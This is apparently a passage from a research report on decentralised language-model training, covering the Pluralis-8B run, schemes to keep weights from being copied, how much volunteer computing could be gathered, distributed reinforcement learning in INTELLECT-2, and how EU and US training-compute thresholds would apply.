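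Contributors supplied less of this than the number of nodes suggests. The table shows the machines in each part of the model during a stable period of the run:

| Part of the model | Layers | Machines | Combined peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of time GPUs were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 from Pluralis | 4,030 | 87% |
| Five middle stages | 20 | 20 from Pluralis, about 60 from contributors | 27,658 | 42% to 50% |
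| Last stage | 6 | 16 from Pluralis | 8,061 | 81% |

The first and last stages, which ran entirely on Pluralis's machines, accounted for 30% of the total peak speed. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were as fast as the others it used, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total. The run shows that contributors' graphics cards can do useful work in a large pipeline, but not that they could have trained the model without the company's hardware.

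GPUs in the middle stages were idle about half the time, partly because Pluralis had provided spare capacity in case contributors left. Bandwidth above the required minimum did not affect how much work a contributor did. Contributors with longer delays did up to 40% less work, but they also tended to have slower cards, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

The bandwidth requirement would still exclude many homes. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor might need to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy times, two to three times a typical home upload speed. Only about 40 megabits per second of this is for activations and gradients. Most of the rest is for averaging weights within ten seconds, so a slower schedule might make the system usable on ordinary home connections. But more averaging rounds failed in simulations with 50 and 100 megabits per second.

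### How well the model learned

Avraham and colleagues judge the run by its training loss, which ended at 2.41. They compare it with a centralised run that used the same data, compression and averaging method, but on reliable, identical machines. The centralised run had a lower loss, by a gap they describe as small without giving a figure. The centralised run covers only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps.

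This comparison tests the effect of unreliable and unequal machines, but not the combined effect of all Pluralis's changes to ordinary training, since the reference run included most of them. Pluralis also stopped training well before the end of its planned schedule of about 155,000 steps, when the learning rate was still fairly high. The loss would probably have fallen further with more training, which makes it hard to compare the resulting model with others of its size.

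Around step 40,000 of the run, many contributors left at once and the loss rose briefly, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

Pluralis studied such problems more systematically with the 1-billion-parameter model, using identical GPUs and artificially slowed connections. Training stayed close to the undisturbed run when some workers processed ten times as much text as others. The gap in Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo was only 18%, although Pluralis's slow workers had slow connections rather than slow chips.

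Failed averaging rounds did more harm. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round, and it recovered once the failing workers left. A worker in Agora therefore shuts itself down if it fails in two out of three rounds. The 85% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single run in which the team varied the failures over time.

### What stays under central control

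Participants could join without personal approval, but Pluralis still controlled most of the system. A central service called the Authorizer checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, and decided which stage the applicant would hold. It also issued the digital credentials that machines used to recognise one another. These expired soon after they were issued, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew them.

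The company's machines also did all the weight averaging, because losing a machine that did this would affect every worker in the stage. They saved a copy of each stage with a cloud provider every 500 steps, and new contributors downloaded it from there. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without a central operator.

Agora guards against malicious participants mainly by checking that they run unmodified software, whereas Gauntlet tests their updates. A participant who fooled Agora's check could send false activations or weights, and the company's tests cover machine failures but not this kind of attack.

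### Can participants be kept from copying the model?

Pluralis had the full weights of Pluralis-8B, because it ran machines in every stage and saved copies of all the stages, even though it says that no single party ever holds the full weights of a model trained this way. Contributors never received the first or last stage, so they didn't have the full weights.

The company keeps the weights from participants for a commercial reason. If anyone could copy the finished model, nobody would need to pay the network to use it, and contributors would have no revenue to share. Splitting the model isn't enough to prevent copying in an open network, because someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage.

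*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to stop this by changing the stages regularly, so that parts collected at different times don't fit together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 0.5, so together they multiply by 3. The network then multiplies the first number by 4 and divides the second by 4, giving 24 and 0.125, which together still multiply by 3. But if someone copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it, their copy would multiply by 6 × 0.125, or 0.75, instead of 3.

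The real method does this with large random matrices, which an attacker can't guess. After each change, the machines delete the matrix they used. New participants have to wait for two rounds of changes before joining, because someone who saw two consecutive versions could work out how to match them.

The protection depends on how much of the network an attacker controls. For a model with 30 stages and ten copies of each, the team's formula gives an attacker with 1% of the machines practically no chance of collecting a matching set, even over a million rounds. With 10% of the machines, the chance is about 27% in any three consecutive rounds, so the attacker would soon succeed. The formula assumes the network repeatedly reassigns machines at random. The team also suggests keeping each machine in one stage, which should lower the risk.

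Mismatched parts still have some value to a thief. The team assembled a 1-billion-parameter model from parts that didn't fit and trained it until it worked again. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch, so a thief might save up to 40%. That saving is a weak incentive to steal a small model, but it could be worth a large sum for a frontier model.

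In other tests, 10,000 rounds of changes barely affected the performance of two finished models. Training also worked normally with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and took 1.6% longer. However, Long and colleagues simulated the whole network on a single machine, and did not test attacks that exploit timing or other information leaking from real computers.

The method also doesn't work with Adam or AdamW, the optimisers used in most of the runs described so far. Adam's average of squared gradients doesn't keep the gradients' signs, which the machines would need to convert it after each change. The team used Muon instead. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, and Avraham and colleagues don't list the protection among the run's components, so it has yet to be shown in a real network.

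Long and colleagues acknowledge that if it did work, it would create a safety problem. People could still test the model by asking it questions, but nobody could inspect its weights or easily shut it down, and it would be unclear who was legally responsible for it. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. This would require enough participants to be willing to act, including those who earn money from the model.

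## How much computing power volunteers could gather

Covenant-72B, the largest known training run over the internet, used about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Low-bandwidth methods let more machines train a model together, but people still have to supply those machines.

In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

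### Why bandwidth may not be the limit

INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth in only two ways, by synchronising every 100 steps and by sending 8-bit updates. Sending 4-bit updates would halve the traffic, and also sending only a quarter of the entries would reduce it to an eighth. The same connections could then support a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase training text in proportion to model size, so this model would take about 64 times as much computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that sending updates while computation continues, as Streaming DiLoCo does, could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation.

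Multiplying these factors gives a model with 160 billion parameters and a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4 used and about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Developers could go further by synchronising less often or sending fewer entries, but Sarfi and colleagues found that very rare synchronisation and very sparse updates don't combine well. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the methods are untested at scale or in combination, and that some will fail.

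Covenant-72B supports the first step of this argument. It had about seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, close to the eightfold increase that Epoch AI thought possible. However, its training used only eight times as much computation, rather than 64 times, because Covenant AI trained it on about the same amount of text. Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for, and the shortage of computing power seems to have been a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

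### When the trends would meet

Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI says closing a 1,000-fold gap would take five and a half years, but at that rate it would take almost exactly five, since 4^5 is 1,024. Decentralised training would then catch up at the end of 2030, not in mid-2031.

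The more serious problem is that growth seems to have slowed. As of early October 2026, no published run over the internet appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March. The other notable runs of 2026 were much smaller:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 servers at a time |
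| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | About 60 from contributors, 44 from Pluralis |
| Bittensor run begun in June | 3 billion | 50 billion (target) | 9 × 10^20 (target) | 128, each with a different owner |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single GPUs |

Orion-100B had the most parameters but used the least computation. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each on A100s, an older type of data-centre GPU. The company stopped the run after about two days to save money. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, training on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years. The run is still useful evidence of efficiency, because the GPUs trained about 65% as fast as equivalent ones in a single data centre. But they were in five US data centres, and their median upload speed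 of 856 megabits per second was much faster than most homes have.

TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes the June run, which comes closer to the idea of strangers pooling their machines. Even if the run reached its target, it would have used about a five-hundredth as much computation as Covenant-72B. CrowdGPT, an even smaller project, gives participants a starting model of about 500 million parameters.

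Some companies have announced or promoted larger models. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Teutonic's trillion-parameter run would start in mid-to-late May, but there is no sign that it did. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* compares the company's own 107-billion-parameter system favourably with Covenant-72B. But it describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework, and its headline result is the system's speed, rather than the quality of a model it trained.

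Covenant-72B came almost 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is an increase of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but at that rate the gap would never close.

The frontier has probably moved too, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. With growth of fivefold a year, a leading run in October 2026 would use about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 7,800 times as much as Covenant-72B. The catch-up date depends heavily on these assumptions:

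| Starting point | Gap | Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Date of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Epoch AI's figures | 1,000-fold | 20-fold | End of 2030 |
| October 2026, frontier still at Grok 4's level | 1,000-fold | 20-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| October 2026, frontier on trend | 7,800-fold | 20-fold | Spring 2033 |
| October 2026, frontier on trend | 7,800-fold | 10-fold | Autumn 2039 |
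| October 2026, frontier on trend | 7,800-fold | 5-fold | Never |

All the dates assume that the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year. A slowdown there would bring them forward.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin as ceilings

Growth of 20-fold a year can't continue for long without an enormous supply of hardware. Epoch AI judges how much might be available by looking at what earlier projects gathered.

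The first comparison is with Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the project reached about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, this came from 2 million devices and was 15 times the speed of the largest supercomputer at the time. Gensyn is building a decentralised computing network, so it has an interest in making volunteer computing look promising.

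If Folding@home had kept up this speed for 100 days of training, it would have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have been enough for GPT-4 but is only about a 24th of what Grok 4 used. The estimate is generous in assuming that a peak could last for more than three months, but it may be too low because today's graphics cards are much faster. The average Folding@home device contributed about 1.2 trillion operations per second, while a good home card today might manage 50 trillion in training. Two million such cards could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months if they worked together perfectly. But Folding@home's volunteers had all kinds of computers, and few people own a card this fast.

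The other comparison is with the money invested in Bitcoin mining chips, since the chips themselves can't train language models. Epoch AI multiplies the network's total speed by the cost of adding capacity and gets about $30 billion. It estimates that this would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a training run. Comben (2026), in *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*, puts the cost of such a site at $38 billion, so Epoch AI's one-gigawatt estimate may be slightly high.

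Bitcoin shows that thousands of independent owners will buy expensive hardware if they expect to make a profit. But mining is far easier to coordinate than training. Miners work separately, hardly need to communicate, and can prove almost instantly that they have done the work. The network also pays them in a currency that people already buy. A training network would need another source of money, such as selling access to its model.

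From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as today. It says this would allow the current growth to continue for three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, training runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. To last three to six years, growth would have to slow to about fourfold a year, which is slower than at the frontier.

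This correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion. Even if decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year, they would not reach the Bitcoin ceiling until late 2028. By then, the frontier would have grown almost 100-fold from Grok 4's level, to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 16 times the ceiling. Better chips would raise the ceiling, and Gensyn expected the cost of computation to fall by 80% to 90% by the end of the decade. But even a tenfold increase would leave the ceiling below the frontier.

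Epoch AI's figure for the largest active network also needs correcting. Epoch puts the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. However, the number of tokens that Covenant's peers processed implies a useful speed of only about 7 × 10^16 while they were computing. The average was about 3 × 10^16 over the whole project, from 12 September 2025, when the run began according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, to the announcement in March. Epoch's figure may be closer to the theoretical speed of the hardware. Folding@home's peak was less than three times Epoch's figure, which doesn't fit with 30-fold room for growth. But it was about 34 times the useful speed of 7 × 10^16, so the 30-fold estimate looks reasonable.

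Many more AI chips exist outside these networks. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 150,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, or about 1% of the total. Many chips may sit idle for long periods, but a decentralised project would have to persuade their owners to offer them, and would compete with everyone else who wants to rent them. Epoch AI expects such projects to get access to only a fraction of this hardware.

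### How many home graphics cards it would take

To use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a network needs a useful speed of:

**5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second**

This is about 800 times the speed of Covenant's network. Reaching it would take about 1.16 million home graphics cards running day and night, if each did 50 trillion useful operations per second. The average machine in the Pluralis-8B run did about 85 trillion, which would lower the number to about 680,000, but many of those machines used data-centre GPUs.

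These numbers assume that a large network learns as much from each operation as a data centre does. In practice, adding replicas to DiLoCo makes training less efficient. Epoch AI starts from its estimate of a 1.5-fold loss with eight replicas and assumes that every further eightfold increase has the same effect:

**extra computation = 1.5^(log₈ N)**

where N is the number of nodes. For 10,000 nodes, the exponent is about 4.4 and the result is 6. The network would need six times as much computation, or about 7 million cards.

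This is a very long extrapolation. Ten thousand nodes is 1,250 times the eight replicas behind the estimate, and almost 80 times the 128 replicas that Horoi and colleagues tested with a small model. The result also depends heavily on which measurement one starts from. Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrank as models grew, at least up to a few billion parameters. Applying the same formula to their smallest and largest eight-replica models gives very different numbers:

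| Starting point | Extra computation, 8 replicas | Extra computation, 10,000 nodes | Home cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 35 million parameters | 2.2-fold | 33-fold | 38 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 7 million |
| Model with 2.4 billion parameters | 1.25-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.1 million |

A frontier model is hundreds of times larger than 2.4 billion parameters, so the penalty could be smaller than any of these. But nobody knows whether the penalty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 128 replicas, so it could also be larger. One concern is that the replicas have to share a batch. Even with DeepSeek-V3's very large batch of 63 million tokens, each of 10,000 nodes would process only about 6,300 tokens per step, which is one or two long sequences.

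Memory makes the plan even harder. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have about 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, each replica would need about 33 terabytes of memory, or nearly 1,400 home cards with 24 GB each. Seven million cards would form about 5,000 replicas, the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's 10,000 nodes. But the cards within each replica would have to exchange activations over home connections, as in Agora, which has only been shown to work with about 100 machines. The sixfold penalty doesn't account for this communication.

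### Owners who come and go

The calculation so far assumes that every card runs nonstop for 100 days. A volunteer who leaves a computer on for eight hours a night supplies a third of that. Many people also join a project and then lose interest. Acurast, a company that runs computing jobs on people's phones, told Comben that more than 335,000 phones had joined its network but only around 40,000 were fully active on an average day. If graphics-card owners were active at the same rate, a network would need about 58 million of them to keep 7 million cards running. By comparison, Gensyn says SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, peaked at just over 5 million participants.

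Owners of expensive graphics cards may behave differently from people who volunteer their phones. The median contributor would probably be more committed in a project with entry requirements, such as Agora, but the average stay there was about three days, which is short compared with a 100-day run.

Differences between machines and networks also cause problems, and researchers disagree about how serious they are. Epoch AI thinks that good engineering can handle unequal and unreliable devices. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that these problems remain unsolved at the scale needed for broad participation. They point out that firewalls often block incoming connections, that mobile devices keep changing their internet addresses, and that combining updates from cards with different number formats can introduce unnoticed errors. Their system avoids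 some of these problems by having every machine connect outwards to a cloud server. They tested it at several universities, with models of up to about a billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence of how it would work on millions of home computers.

### Electricity and payment

Volunteers also have to pay for electricity. If a computer with a suitable card draws 400 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for 100 days would cost $144. An enthusiast might accept this, but 7 million computers would draw 2.8 gigawatts and cost their owners about $1 billion in total. They would also use more electricity than a data centre doing the same training, because of the sixfold penalty.

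Gensyn argues that such costs naturally limit projects that rely on donations, and that networks that pay their participants can grow much larger. Covenant-72B paid its participants, although it is sometimes presented as a volunteer project. BlockEden.xyz describes them as anonymous people "on home internet connections". But each peer ran a server with eight B200s, which Cruz estimates costs about $50 an hour to rent. At that rate, a 91-day run costs about $109,000 per server, and people who spend this much expect to be paid.

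At the speed of Covenant's peers, reaching 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second would take about 13,600 such servers. Renting them for 100 days would cost $1.6 billion, or nearly $10 billion with the sixfold penalty. A project that size would be commercial, and anyone who could fund it could rent the same chips in one place and avoid most of the penalty.

Cheaper hardware might change this calculation. Cruz reports that 16 separate A100s, enough for one copy of Orion-100B, cost about $20 an hour, and that interruptible machines are discounted by up to 90%. But the 16 A100s have far less computing power than eight B200s, so the lower price makes it easier to join but may not make training cheaper. Macrocosmos plans to test interruptible machines and home graphics cards in later runs.

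Paying in tokens also makes a network depend on the token's price. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, TAO fell by 15% according to The Block, or by 20% to 28% according to BlockEden.xyz. After a fall like this, a participant who rents a server in dollars could lose money overnight and might leave in the middle of a run. Bittensor's developers responded by proposing to make subnet owners lock up their tokens for months or years, so that they can't easily sell everything and leave. This might make the owners more reliable, but it wouldn't guarantee that the people with the GPUs will stay.

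### Data and sabotage

A frontier run needs far more text than any decentralised project has used. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2-trillion-parameter model in the example would need about 41 trillion tokens, almost 40 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Finding enough good text would be harder than sending it to participants, because each of 10,000 nodes would need only about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 16 GB.

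Decentralised training could have an advantage in access to data. Luo and colleagues argue that much of the world's useful data is private and that its owners can't or won't give it to a central developer. Institutions could instead train on their own data and share only the updates. This seems more promising for groups of hospitals or universities than for individual volunteers, who have little text of their own.

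A larger network also attracts more people who want to cheat or cause damage. Gensyn notes that some participants cheated even in SETI@home, where there was no money to gain. Payment gives people more reason to cheat, since they can earn tokens by sending plausible but worthless updates instead of doing the work. When Macrocosmos first opened its training system to the public in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately, which Cruz attributes to overload and attacks. The company later ran Orion-100B only on machines it had rented.

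SETI@home could give the same piece of work to two volunteers and compare their answers. Doing this for every training update would at least double the computation needed.

### Why reinforcement learning suits slow connections

Reinforcement learning avoids many of these problems. In this type of training, a pretrained model attempts tasks, and the developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes a great deal of computation, but each attempt is independent of the others, so the machines generating them can send back plain text and don't have to exchange gradients or activations.

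Volunteers have done similar work for game-playing programs. Gensyn reports that Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go, used volunteers' computers from 2017 to 2021 to play more than ten million games against itself.

Prime Intellect applied the idea to a language model in 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how the company improved QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone with suitable hardware could generate attempts, while a trusted cluster did the training. Each round worked as follows:

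1. Relay servers sent the latest weights to the contributors' machines, called workers.
2. The workers attempted 256 problems, with 16 attempts at each. A program scored every answer as right or wrong and also took into account how close the attempt was to a requested length.
3. Trusted machines checked a sample of the attempts.
4. The central cluster compared the 16 attempts at each problem, and updated the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

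Workers kept generating attempts with weights that were two or more steps old while newer weights transferred in the background. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using weights up to four steps old did not slow learning.

The weights took up 62 GB and reached the workers in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. At 200 megabits per second, the download would take 41 minutes. Uploads were much smaller, since even a 10,000-token attempt is only about 40 kilobytes of text. This suits home connections, which are usually much faster for downloads than for uploads. But the weights alone would need three home graphics cards with 24 GB each, and the rules did not allow a compressed model that would fit on one.

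The team also found a way to detect cheating without much computation. While generating text, each worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. To check that the worker used the right model, a validator processes the finished text all at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. Other checks stop workers from choosing easy problems or ending their answers early. Workers who fail are penalised and removed. A training update in DiLoCo cannot be checked with so little computation.

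Workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, or more than 80% of the total. One reason is that a problem is useless for training under this method if all 16 attempts at it get the same score, so the workers had to keep attempting problems until they had enough useful ones. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, far more than in any of the pretraining runs described above.

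Over two weeks, the model became clearly better at the problems it trained on, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that it improved on QwQ-32B. It did not learn to match a requested length precisely, which they attribute to the short run. The experiment shows that a large, open group of contributors can do most of the work in this kind of training. But the contributors started from QwQ-32B, which a company had already put through pretraining and reinforcement learning on its own hardware.

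### Why INTELLECT-3 returned to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on its own cluster (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Training took two months on 512 H200s, a newer version of the H100, connected at 400 gigabits per second. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and did better than some much larger models.

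The design suggests several reasons for using a single cluster, though this is partly a guess:

- **Larger weights.** At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 212 GB. Sending them to workers at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take 48 minutes, and a worker would need nine home cards to hold them.
- **Faster updates.** The machines generating attempts switched to new weights as soon as they were ready, even in the middle of an answer. The team considered this critical for long attempts, which would otherwise rely on increasingly outdated weights.
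- **More complicated tasks.** Some problems asked the model to repair real software in up to 200 steps, running commands along the way. The team built a central service to run this code safely, and programming problems alone used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning.** Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a large set of worked examples, which requires the usual exchange of gradients.

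None of these makes decentralised reinforcement learning impossible. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3 to prepare the way for larger decentralised runs, because the software separates generation from training. But Prime Intellect's business has so far moved away from decentralised training. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was offering customers training on GPUs it manages itself.

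Reinforcement learning could make volunteers more useful if it takes up a growing share of frontier training. In its study of a 10-gigawatt run, Epoch AI expected much of the computation to go to generating attempts and artificial training data, both of which are easier to spread across many sites than pretraining. This would reduce the need for fast connections and the penalty for having many nodes. Matching Grok 4 would still take more than a million home cards, and the cards at each location would together need enough memory to run a frontier model.

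## Laws that set duties by training compute

The European Union and some US states impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. A decentralised run could come under these laws long before it reached frontier scale. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and California's is 10^26 FLOP.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

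The most detailed case for compute thresholds comes from Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written mainly at the Institute for Law & AI. They list six useful properties of training compute:

- It tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and so with the harm the model could do.
- Developers can't cut it much without making the model worse.
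- It is a number, so it leaves little room for interpretation.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts.
- Outsiders can check it afterwards, for example against the chip-hours that a cloud company billed.
- It is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using training compute as a first filter to decide which models need capability tests. They point out that a model can be tested only once it exists, that the tests are expensive and unstandardised, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defend the same two-stage approach.

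Decentralised training leaves the first three properties intact but weakens the others. The organisers of an open run don't know how many people will join, and Covenant AI got fewer peers than it had planned for. No single cloud company bills for the whole run. Many participants share the cost, so a project can cross the threshold without being a rich company.

### How the EU counts compute

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicator that the lower level applies, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

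The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into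 Force*).

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Several of the counting rules bear on low-bandwidth methods:

- **Averaged weights.** When a provider combines several sets of weights, the compute behind all of them counts. A DiLoCo run with 20 replicas therefore can't count only one.
- **Number formats.** Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.
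- **Generated training data.** For the 10^25 threshold, the compute used to generate data counts unless the data is public, even if the provider discards most of it. This would probably include the attempts that contributors generated for INTELLECT-2.
- **Repeated calculations.** Recomputing activations to save memory doesn't count, so Agora's second forward pass would be left out.

The guidelines don't address updates that a network rejects, such as the 30% of submissions that went unused in the Covenant-72B run. The general rule covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so rejected updates probably don't count. It is also unclear whether a set of independent paths, like those in the DiPaCo experiments, would count as one model or many. If each path counted as a separate model, a developer could use a great deal of compute without any path reaching a threshold.

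Providers can estimate training compute in two ways, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. The first uses the hardware:

**compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

The first method is awkward for an open network, where the machines differ and their number keeps changing. The provider would have to calculate compute for each period separately and add up the results. The second method, for dense models, uses the standard formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens, which requires no information about the machines. As long as someone records how many tokens the network has processed, counting compute this way is no harder than in a data centre.

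### US thresholds

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had the same main threshold, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

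California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also address frontier AI. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended definitions largely follow California's.

| Law | Threshold | Who is bound | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicator) | The provider | Compute that directly updates the model | Models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based |
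| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The provider | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | The same |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Whoever trained the model or began training it | The original run and later modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No condition on where training takes place |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

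California places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

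None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are. But Biden's order had a second reporting rule for very large computing clusters within a single data centre. A network of small sites would not have met that definition, whatever its total computing power.

### Where the decentralised runs stand

All the known decentralised pretraining runs are far below the thresholds for the most advanced models, but two exceed the EU's lower indicator:

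| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Yes | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Consilience, at 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Yes | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | No | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | No | 0.26% | 0.03% |

To qualify, a model that exceeds the indicator must also be able to do a wide range of tasks competently. Covenant-72B probably qualifies, since it performs comparably to LLaMA-2-70B. The case for the Consilience checkpoint is weaker because it did no better than guessing on MMLU.

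A run would need 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the largest decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, one would reach that level in about a year. At fivefold a year, it would take almost two. A run would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2029 at the slower one. The run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI considers technically feasible would be above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but well below California's.

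### Who is responsible for a shared run?

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The model can be free, but it must be supplied as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission says the provider for a group project will usually be the coordinator, but may be the group itself, depending on the case.

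Covenant-72B fits the usual case. Covenant AI chose the model, data and training schedule, and the result carries its name. Several other parties were involved, but the case against each of them is much weaker:

- **The authors of the code.** Publishing a training method doesn't place a model on the market. Here the question hardly arises, because the main authors worked for or with the coordinator.
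- **The contributors.** They supplied computation for someone else's model and did not release it under their own names.
- **The website that hosts the weights.** The guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, and not the repository that stores it.
- **The leading validator.** It decided which updates counted, so it had real influence over training. But it would be a provider only if it also released the model as its own.

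A volunteer group with no company behind it might escape the Act by arguing that its release wasn't commercial. A network that pays its members in tokens and hopes to profit from the model would find that argument harder to make.

The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to supply technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, and must not charge for access. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

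California's law would not apply to Covenant-72B, but it could apply if a similar network trained a model with 10^26 operations. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model or initiated its training, and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. If 20 contributors shared the work equally, each would supply only 5 × 10^24 operations, so none would qualify alone. The coordinator would have initiated the training, and the natural reading is that it also "used" the contributors' machines, as a company uses chips that it rents. The definition doesn't settle whether that reading is correct, or whether the contributors would count as one group.

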